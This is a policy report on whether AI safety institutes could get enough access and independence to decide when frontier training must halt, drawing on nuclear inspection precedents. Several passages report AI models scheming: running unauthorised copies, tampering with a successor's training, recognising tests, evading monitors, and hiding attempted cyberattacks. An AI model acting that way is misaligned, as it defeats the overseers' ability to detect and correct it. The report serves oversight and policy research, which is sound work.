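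No past model has escaped human control for good, so testing the indicators on past models could show only that they predict smaller incidents. People who think those incidents have little to do with real loss of control would still object to a halt, and they might be right. But an institute that couldn't predict even the smaller incidents shouldn't be trusted to predict loss of control. UK AISI's forecasts of hacking ability, which it has tested more closely than any other ability, were too low throughout 2026.

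## Access to models before they are released

UK AISI can download a model whose weights are public, but it can test any other model only with the developer's permission, and developers have usually given it access shortly before release. To determine whether a treaty's conditions for a halt had been met, an institute would need earlier and fuller access.

### What testers would need to see

Tests on the final version of a model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in because it arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a London group that tests models for scheming, thinks some of the worst loss-of-control risks arise when a company uses an unreleased model for its own work. The model might run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training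 of its successor.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make before it can safely go on building frontier models. Checking them takes several kinds of access:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers. Testers need the training tasks, the rules for scoring them, and checkpoints from along the way, so that they can see when a bad habit appeared and what encouraged it.
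- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour. Testers need a version without safeguards, because a refusal may show only that a filter works. They also need the model's activations, in case the model recognises the test.
- The model never attempted subversion while the company's staff were using it. Only the records of internal use can show this.
- Someone would notice if the model were planning it. Testers need the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and they need to try out the monitors themselves.

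Institutes also need to talk to staff. A log can show that a monitor raised an alert, but may not show that the people on duty had stopped taking alerts seriously.

Companies have given outsiders some of this access for years. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests on early checkpoints since GPT-4. For the June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR used the models through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the company's own computers. This access is generous by industry standards, but it would let METR check only parts of Apollo's list. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

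Outside testers have also had limited time with models before release, from less than a week to more than 20 working days. A few days is rarely enough to design and run a new experiment when a test gives an unexpected result.

### The White House request of September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only and did not give the model to UK AISI. This was the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the matter with Burnham in the House of Commons on 9 September, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

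Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, gave a favourable account of its access in a letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He credited the institute's "trusted relationships" with developers, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

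The explanation came out on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays Politico's account that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The last claim can't be quite right, since only weeks earlier UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

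A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day. Neither company confirmed it publicly, but Anthropic's announcement said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that the company was coordinating with the government to widen access. The timing was awkward for Burnham, who had met Trump in New York that week and was promoting UK AISI as a leader in AI safety. The US government had already blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

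The White House then backed down. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the change on 12 October. He had lobbied for it and credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. NDTV Profit reported that when Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He added that he was very confident Britain would be able to test the latest models.

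In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days between the Politico report and the reversal. The wait for Mythos 5.1 was longer, because Anthropic had launched it 40 days before the reversal. The jump on the Zero Energy test took about two months, so a 40-day wait is long enough to miss most of a similar change.

### What the episode means for a network

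Britain, a close American ally with the best-funded institute in the world, lost early access to models because one White House office made a request. The administration didn't need a law or a formal order, and it gave its reasons only after the story leaked. Most other members of the institutes' network also depend on models from American companies, and few have as much to offer in return.

The American reason for holding the model back was serious. If a model can break into well-defended networks, a government will want to fix its own systems before anyone else gets the model. This makes the problem worse, because the reason becomes stronger as models become more dangerous, so a government is most likely to hold back the very models that a trigger finding would concern. Foreign governments have the same worry about their own networks, which gives them a reason to want the model sooner.

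The reversal only removed an objection and didn't oblige any company to share anything. Still, one could read it hopefully, since Washington gave way in less than three weeks, perhaps because it also gains from British testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and any developer would want to know about those.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI depend less on early access, support British firms that audit AI, and research ways to verify what AI systems and their developers do. This is sensible advice for an institute that wants to stay useful whatever the US government decides. But it doesn't help a treaty that relies on the institutes to say when training must stop, because they can't do that without access to the models.

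A treaty could accommodate the American concern by giving the country where the developer is based a fixed head start of, say, seven days to protect its own systems, after which the other testers would automatically receive the same access. A fixed delay would do the network little harm, but an open-ended one would leave it waiting for the government with the most to lose from a halt to grant access.

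### What the law can compel

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and Ritchie complained in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* in August 2026 that the government had still not delivered it. After the Hugging Face break-in, ministers were asked in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the speech he gave on the day he announced the American reversal. He recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four inspectors to enforce them. With AI, Britain has the experts but no law for them to enforce. Seven weeks after the speech,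 10 Downing Street was still only asking companies to cooperate.

American arrangements are voluntary too. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Biden's now-defunct executive order used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety test results, but it didn't make them hand over the models. Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, which helps only after something has gone wrong.

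In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the most direct federal bill on testing. It would set up a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, which also runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and could not release a model until they had complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. Because the programme would test for loss of control, among other risks, the bill would give an American deciding body much of what it needs, although it would ban only release, not training.

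Amodei asked Congress on 30 November for a wider law that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies and let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. The Business Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for reining in advanced AI systems* reports that big Democratic gains in the midterm elections have made safety legislation more likely. But Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which reprints an Axios article, reports no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

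US states have moved faster than the federal government. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety rules, report serious incidents, and give the state summaries of the risks of using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar disclosure and incident-reporting rules, and Illinois requires outside audits. Under these laws, the public and the state mostly learn what a company says it is doing. None of them gives government testers the right to examine a model in training.

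The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the documents and information it needs to check whether the developer of a general-purpose model is complying. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It can require access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

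Those powers were only four months old at the end of November, too new to judge by results, but their limits are clearer. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its preamble largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally. The AI Office would therefore probably have no authority over the kind of model that would most concern a halt treaty, such as one that OpenAI or Anthropic was still training in the United States and had not sold to anyone in Europe, even if the company's own researchers relied on it every day.

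### Why compulsion is hard

Companies object mainly that early access could expose their trade secrets. A checkpoint and the method used to train it may be worth billions to a rival, and US law treats such secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. A testing law could address this objection by promising confidentiality, provided the government kept the promise. An international body would find such a promise harder to keep, because some of its members would be governments that want their own companies to catch up.

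The Fourth Amendment would restrict surprise inspections because it limits searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace-safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm against the owner's wishes. The court makes an exception for industries with a long history of close regulation, but in a 2015 case about hotel registers it listed only four such industries: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards. Still, an inspector can usually get a warrant for a routine inspection without evidence of a crime, so the amendment would delay testers more than stop them.

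National security is the harder obstacle. The 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security and barred inspectors from sending American samples to laboratories abroad. If Congress attached the same terms to a halt treaty, the White House could lawfully do in any future case what it did informally in September 2026.

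Companies and governments both worry that model weights will leak, and giving a copy to each institute in the network would create more places to steal them from. Testers could instead work remotely on a model that stays on the developer's computers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines this arrangement for access to a model's internals. The remote connection would also need protection against theft.

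Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that testers have secrets to protect too. If a developer can read the test questions, it can train the model to pass them. A government's questions about weapons may also be classified. So neither side wants to run the test on the other's computers. Secure hardware that runs the test without showing either side the other's data would solve much of this problem, if both governments trusted its maker.

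David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and the makers of small custom models cannot. He has a point about a general licensing law, but the objection matters much less for a treaty that applies only above a high compute threshold, where every developer is already spending heavily.

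*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would put independent examiners inside AI companies. It notes that the Pentagon already stations staff in its contractors' factories to watch weapons being built. Those contractors accept inspectors because the Pentagon is their customer. AI companies have many other customers, so to place examiners in them the government would need a law, or a contract the companies didn't want to lose.

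### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI offered voluntary access as an alternative to compulsory access. Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research welcomed the pledges in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

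Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The evaluators can observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. But Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that no one should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. In October Anthropic also gave employee-level access to METR, which is much more independent. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and points out that large banks get whole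 teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff.

OpenAI began with a small pilot and signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the terms.

| Evaluators inside OpenAI | What they can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research, one researcher each, 21 July to 11 August | Internal code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's own devices | A broad summary of a 61-page report; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions on their own |
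| Apollo Research, six people for four months | Selected unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, records from monitors, some researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, and Apollo can say how that affects its conclusions |
| METR, on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour in training and tests, records from monitors | Terms not given |
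| Transluce, six weeks | Selected unreleased models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results | Nothing about results on models that only OpenAI uses |

The fourth group, Goodfire, will study models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

This access is much better than anyone outside the companies had a year earlier. The July pilot found ways for agents to evade OpenAI's monitoring, though METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes. The publishing terms have also improved, since Apollo can explain how a redaction weakens its case and OpenAI can't demand a cut just because a finding is unfavourable.

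The access OpenAI gives outside evaluators still isn't what Altman promised. thezvi notes that the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of the four projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired after they had worked with outside groups, says that auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. The three were ostensibly fired for sharing information improperly. Whether or not the firings were justified, they will make other staff more careful about what they tell evaluators, and talking to staff is often the quickest way to find out what a company is worried about.

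For a halt treaty, the larger weakness is that none of these terms gives a government body the full findings. Embedded evaluators report everything to the company but only part of it to the public. Anthropic's policy includes an independent review if it heavily redacts a risk report on a very capable model, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but a reviewer brought in by the company can't order a halt either. The simplest fix would be to send the unredacted report to the deciding body on the day the company receives it. That would give an institute evidence from inside the company without putting its own staff there. But the evaluators would then be working partly for a government that could stop the company's training, and a company that now volunteers access might well withdraw it, which is a good reason to require the arrangement by law.

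### What would settle it

Before anyone signs a treaty, governments could test how much access the institutes really have. Members of the network could hold an exercise in which an institute outside the United States asks an American developer for a fixed package on a model still in training: two checkpoints, a version without safeguards, a month of internal-use records, and interviews with five employees of the institute's choosing. The network would publish how many days each item took and who refused what. It should repeat the exercise and make at least one request when the US government would prefer that the developer refuse.

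If the British and Japanese institutes got the whole package within a couple of weeks, that would be strong evidence that the network could find that an American model had met the treaty's condition for a halt. If only the American institute got it, the other members could not check its findings on American models. The AI Office's first Article 92 request to an American company, which could be fined for refusing, will also test whether foreign bodies can get access to American models, especially if Washington asks the company to refuse.

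## How far the institutes are independent of their governments

An institute could have full access to a model and still withhold its findings if its government wanted training to continue. Otto Barten recommended the institutes partly because public bodies are independent of the companies they test. But a government that expects AI to bring economic growth and military power may want a training run to finish as much as the company does.

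How well a public body can resist its government depends mostly on five things that outsiders can check:

- whether a law created it, so that only the legislature can close it or change its job
- whether its head has a fixed term and can lose the post only for reasons the law lists, such as misconduct
- whether it has its own budget, which ministers cannot cut at short notice
- whether the law forbids ministers to tell it what to conclude
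- whether it may publish a finding without asking permission

Job security for the head is probably the most important of these. On 1 August 2025 Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, who ran the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after it reported weak job growth. She had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early. An institute head who announced that the country's leading AI company had to stop training would be delivering much worse news than a weak jobs report.

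### Four institutes compared

| | Britain's AI Security Institute | The American institute | EU AI Office | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What created it | An announcement by the prime minister | A Commerce Department decision | A European Commission decision, which the AI Act later built on | A government decision |
| Where it sits | Cabinet Office | The Commerce Department's standards agency | European Commission | A technology agency under the economy ministry |
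| Whose budget it depends on | Cabinet Office | The standards agency | European Commission | The technology agency |
| Who can instruct it | Ministers | The Commerce Secretary | Commissioners, but not national governments | The economy ministry sets its host's goals |

None of the four has a legal right to publish a finding against the wishes of the organisation it belongs to.

Rishi Sunak announced the British institute on 26 October 2023, according to Donelan's *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee. Parliament has never passed a law about the institute, so Andy Burnham could move it without one. When he became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the ministry it belonged to, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported. He moved the institute to the Cabinet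 Office, which supports the prime minister, according to that department's *Machinery of Government changes*. The official page for the AI Security Institute now lists it there, although the institute's own website still names the old ministry.

The Cabinet Office took over AI strategy and the spread of AI through the civil service at the same time as AI safety testing, so one department now both promotes AI and tests how dangerous it is. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role with nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that promoting reactors had weakened its safety work.

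The UK's AI Security Institute and the government have also shared senior staff. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the prime minister's adviser on AI and the institute's chief technology officer. She then became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Nothing suggests that she softened a result, and her access to the prime minister may have helped the institute get a hearing. But a foreign government that had to act on the institute's finding could reasonably wonder whether the prime minister's office had influenced it.

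British officials have some protection. The Civil Service Code, which rests on a 2010 Act, requires them to base their advice on the evidence, and they can complain to an independent commission if a minister demands otherwise. But the same code forbids them to disclose official information without authority, and civil servants who appear before parliamentary committees speak for their ministers. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, told the institute's director in a September letter that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The change of government that summer may explain the delay.

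The American institute belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST was created by a 1901 law, but the Commerce Department set up the institute and decides what it works on. In May 2026 the institute signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these build on earlier partnerships, with terms renegotiated to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI Action Plan. A minister with that control over the terms could also exclude tests that might produce unwelcome results.

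The EU AI Office has a legal independence from national governments that the other institutes lack. EU law forbids commissioners and their officials to take instructions from any government, so the French government could not lawfully order the office to spare a French developer. But commissioners are politicians with trade and industrial policies of their own, and the Commission can move the head of the office to another post. The scientific panel that can send the office a qualified alert is better protected, because the AI Act forbids its experts to take instructions from anyone when doing this work, but they can only warn the office.

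Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency in February 2024. That agency has its own founding law and some autonomy, but the economy ministry sets its goals for several years at a time. Singapore made a research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute. The centre's staff are therefore outside the civil service, but the government funds it.

### What the renamings changed

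Britain renamed its institute on 14 February 2025. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised stronger protection against threats to national security and crime, and announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests, to use AI to help the economy grow.

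Ten days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, explained the change to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech", Kyle (2025) wrote, because his department was dealing with them in other ways. He had also "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. The instruction was sensible, but it showed that he could direct the institute's work. On the same day he told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). That is only partly true, since the UK government's founding document for the institute listed harm to society as a testing priority, alongside loss of control.

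The AI Security Institute kept working on loss of control. In his letter, Kyle repeated the *International AI Safety Report*'s warning that danger might come "from the models themselves", and wrote that Britain could not afford to ignore it. Two months later the institute published RepliBench, its self-replication tests. In October 2025 a minister told the Lords that its research covered "risks from autonomous systems" (Lloyd's *AI Security Institute* (2025)), and its December report on AI trends had a chapter on loss of control. Narayan confirmed in March 2026 that the research was continuing, in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Even some of the institute's work on society continued, including a large study of how AI models persuade people, which it published in *Science*.

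The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). According to CIO Dive, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Paulo Carvao of Harvard found the statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick also wanted the centre to uphold national security standards. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to secure innovation.

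In November 2023, the Commerce Department said the original institute's job included standards for safety and for authenticating AI-generated content. By March 2025, Wired reported, NIST had removed the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside researchers who worked with the institute. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's present duties, which include testing American and foreign models, looking for backdoors in rivals' systems, and making voluntary agreements with developers. The page also confirms the name the Associated Press gave in November 2026, but not the budget the AP reported.

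Two of the institute's duties would cause problems for a halt treaty. The first is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Although the list is open-ended, "demonstrable" excludes loss of control, because nobody can demonstrate a loss of control that hasn't happened yet. The second is to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Many people in Washington would describe a halt treaty in those words, so the American member of the network would have a duty to oppose the treaty it was supposed to help enforce.

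In March 2026, NIST gave its advisory committee five focus areas for the institute: spreading AI through the American economy, making other countries more willing to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries (NIST 2026). Loss of control is not on the list, though it could be included under secure deployment.

The latest name follows Trump's September order on vocabulary. The order says that the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage" of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general AI page, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. In late November it asked for comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to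 measuring how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Within about two months, a president had changed the language of a scientific agency's technical guidance, though not its measurements, as far as outsiders can tell.

### Can a government steer a finding by changing the institute?

These changes can be read as evidence that governments can influence an institute's findings without interfering with them directly. A minister who dislikes the direction of the research can rename the institute, give it new duties and wait for the staff to adjust. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the British change this way, and saw the UK institute's work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards using frontier AI in defence.

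The other reading is that politicians renamed the institutes but kept the people who test models. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the new American centre's focus on security and testing models, and thought the harder problem was getting it enough money and authority.

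Britain's record since 2025 fits the second reading better. The institute has published more about loss of control under its new name than it did under the old one. In August 2026, soon after its move to the Cabinet Office, it published tests in which models attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, all without being told to (Eastern Eye). The findings were awkward for a government counting on AI for growth, but it still gave the institute another £120 million in October. The letter of 29 November is weaker evidence, because Burnham wanted to persuade other leaders to act on AI and the warning helped him. No 10 published it the next day, but we don't know what would have happened to a letter he disliked.

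The American institute's independence is harder to judge. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, and developers often removed safeguards for the tests. It still works on relevant problems. It has studied how models cheat on evaluations, and NIST has published its advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, a subject close to loss of control. But both evaluations featured on NIST's pages are of Chinese models, and if an American model had alarmed the testers, the public would probably not know.

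A government could steer its institute and seldom leave a trace. Few ministers would need to order scientists to change a number, because they could leave a subject out of the institute's priorities or decline to renew an agreement that gave it access. There would then be no finding to suppress. The American institute's list of duties therefore matters more than its new name.

### A public adviser that ministers cannot instruct

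The Climate Change Committee, whose advice British ministers must answer in public, has most of the protections that the AI institute lacks. The Climate Change Act 2008 created it, so only Parliament can abolish it. The UK government and the devolved governments appoint its members together, and they can remove one only on grounds that the Act lists, such as being unfit for the job. Ministers may direct how the committee does its work, but the Act bars them from dictating the content of its advice or reports. The committee must publish its advice and lay its progress reports before Parliament.

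Britain's Climate Change Committee has used its legal independence. In June 2023 it reported that it had become markedly less confident than a year earlier that Britain would meet its 2030 climate target, and the government could not stop the report. But the law doesn't protect the committee completely. It depends on government money, and when its chair, Lord Deben, left that month, ministers took about two years to appoint a permanent successor. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. She would first have to win an election and a vote in Parliament, whereas Burnham moved the AI institute with an administrative reshuffle.

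Ministers have so far declined to establish the institute in law. Clark's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the answer to an MP's question in July 2025 about giving it statutory powers, says that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. In June 2026 a member of the Lords wanted it to be able to delay or prevent the launch of dangerous models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Both exchanges were about power over companies. A law could make the institute independent without giving it any such power, as with the Climate Change Committee, which can't order anyone to do anything. A government reluctant to regulate might therefore agree to such a law.

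### What a treaty could require of every institute

A halt treaty could require each member to protect its institute's independence by law. The head would serve a single term of perhaps six years, and a deputy would automatically fill any vacancy, so that a government could not silence the institute by leaving the post empty. The law would fix the budget for several years and bar ministers from removing loss of control from the institute's duties. The institute would also send any trigger finding to its own government and every other member at the same time. This last rule is probably the most important, because a government gains little by withholding a warning that its rivals have already read.

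EU law offers a precedent for making states protect an official in this way, because it requires each country's data protection authority to be completely independent. At the start of 2012, Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner with a new authority, which cut short the commissioner's six-year term. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, and that reorganising an institution did not justify ending its head's term early. But the ruling took more than two years, and the commissioner didn't get his job back. A halt treaty would have no court that strong, and a training run would be over long before any judgment.

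Peer review might work faster. National human rights institutions grade one another against the Paris Principles, which the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1993 and which cover founding laws, funding and dismissal. Only institutions with the top grade can vote in their global alliance. The AI institutes could grade one another in the same way, and each member could use the grades to decide how much weight to give another institute's findings.

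The United States would have trouble complying with a treaty that required the head of its institute to be protected from dismissal. In 2020 and 2021 the Supreme Court struck down limits on the president's power to dismiss the heads of two financial agencies, reasoning that officials who wield executive power must answer to him. An official who could halt a training run would wield a lot of executive power, and a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Congress could probably do more to protect an official who only reports findings, which is a practical reason to have one official make the finding and another order the halt.

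If a country can't or won't protect the head of its institute, the treaty could at least discourage interference. If the government dismissed the head, cut the institute's budget or changed its mandate while it was examining one of that country's models, two other institutes would take over the case and receive all the records. The country could still refuse to cooperate, but it would have to do so openly.

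### How to test an institute's independence

The law shows how easily a government could interfere with its institute, but whether it does will be clear only when the institute finds something the government dislikes. That may happen soon in Britain. Burnham needs American support for his Manchester Compact in 2027, and the institute will be testing American models while he negotiates. A few weeks before a summit, it could find that one of them had tried to disable its monitors. Publishing that result on its usual schedule and in its usual language would be much better evidence of independence than the November letter.

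The equivalent for the American institute would be a critical report on a leading American model that the White House was promoting. Congress could also ask for a list of every evaluation the institute has completed, with the reason for withholding each unpublished one and a secret annex for classified tests. If no evaluation on the list covered loss of control, that would answer part of the question even without a report.

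The institutes could start making tampering easier to detect now. Before showing a finding to ministers, each could lodge a digital fingerprint of the draft with another institute. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the text that does not reveal the contents but stops matching if anyone changes a word. Once the institute could safely release the draft, outsiders could check it against the fingerprint and compare it with the published version. Many differences would have innocent explanations, such as corrections or the removal of dangerous details. But if an institute's warnings regularly became milder after ministers had read them, other governments would have good reason not to let it decide on a halt.

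## What happened to the findings of the nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have long experience of making findings that governments dislike. Governments' responses to those findings are a less encouraging precedent for AI than the control of nuclear weapons, which Robinson and Üzümcü cite as a reason to think the world can control AI too.

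### The nuclear route

Countries that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material and let IAEA inspectors check it. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-country Board of Governors. If the Board finds "non-compliance", the IAEA's statute requires it to tell the country to remedy the breach and to report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions, authorise force or do nothing.

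Governments therefore make the finding, and a different group of governments decides how to respond. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds it surprising that non-compliance has never had an agreed definition. The standard safeguards agreement also lets the Board act when the IAEA is "not able to verify" that a country has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The negotiators added this because they doubted that inspectors would often be able to prove that a country had diverted material to weapons.

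Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, went through the cases up to that year and concluded that none had followed the simple path in the statute. The Board has now found six countries in non-compliance, and Iran twice:

| Country | Date of finding | Votes for, against, abstaining | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | 31, 1, 3 | Inspectors were already dismantling the programme on the Security Council's orders |
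| Romania | June 1992 | No vote | The new government had reported the old one's breach itself |
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | No broad UN sanctions until its first nuclear test in 2006 |
| Libya | March 2004 | No vote | Libya had already agreed to give up its weapons programme |
| Iran | 24 September 2005 | 22, 1, 12 | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | The Security Council took no action |
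| Iran | 12 June 2025 | 19, 3, 11 | Israel attacked the next day |

Findlay takes the shrinking majorities up to 2011 as evidence that the Board had become more political. That is probably part of the explanation, but the cases also got harder. In 1991 Iraq had just lost a war, inspectors were inside its laboratories, and the only vote against came from Iraq itself, which had a seat on the Board. In the Syrian case, Israel had bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 and Syria had cleared the site, so the Board had to rely on inference. A finding that humans were close to losing control of AI would be much more like the Syrian case than the Iraqi one.

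North Korea's case moved quickly. The Board found it in non-compliance a little over ten months after inspectors arrived in May 1992. The first clue was a gap of 60 grams between the nuclear material North Korea had reported and what inspectors found. The IAEA's threshold for a "discrepancy" was 100 grams, so safeguards staff argued about whether to tell the Director General, Hans Blix. They told him, partly because the North Koreans had been evasive. In February 1993 the Board saw American satellite pictures of a suspected waste site, the first time it had been shown a member's intelligence. North Korea's ambassador called the pictures fake. In March, before the Board had voted on non-compliance, North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT.

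Ten months is longer than many frontier training runs. Iran's first case took much longer. The IAEA began reporting on Iran's undeclared nuclear work in 2003. Its Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, after Iran had restarted enrichment.

Iran's first case is the best evidence that a finding can matter. Russia and China voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council in 2006 and then voted for sanctions, and the pressure contributed to the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its programme. The pressure worked for a time because the powers that could have blocked the Council chose not to. Romania and Libya are weaker evidence, since both governments wanted to disclose their violations.

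### Officials who avoided a word

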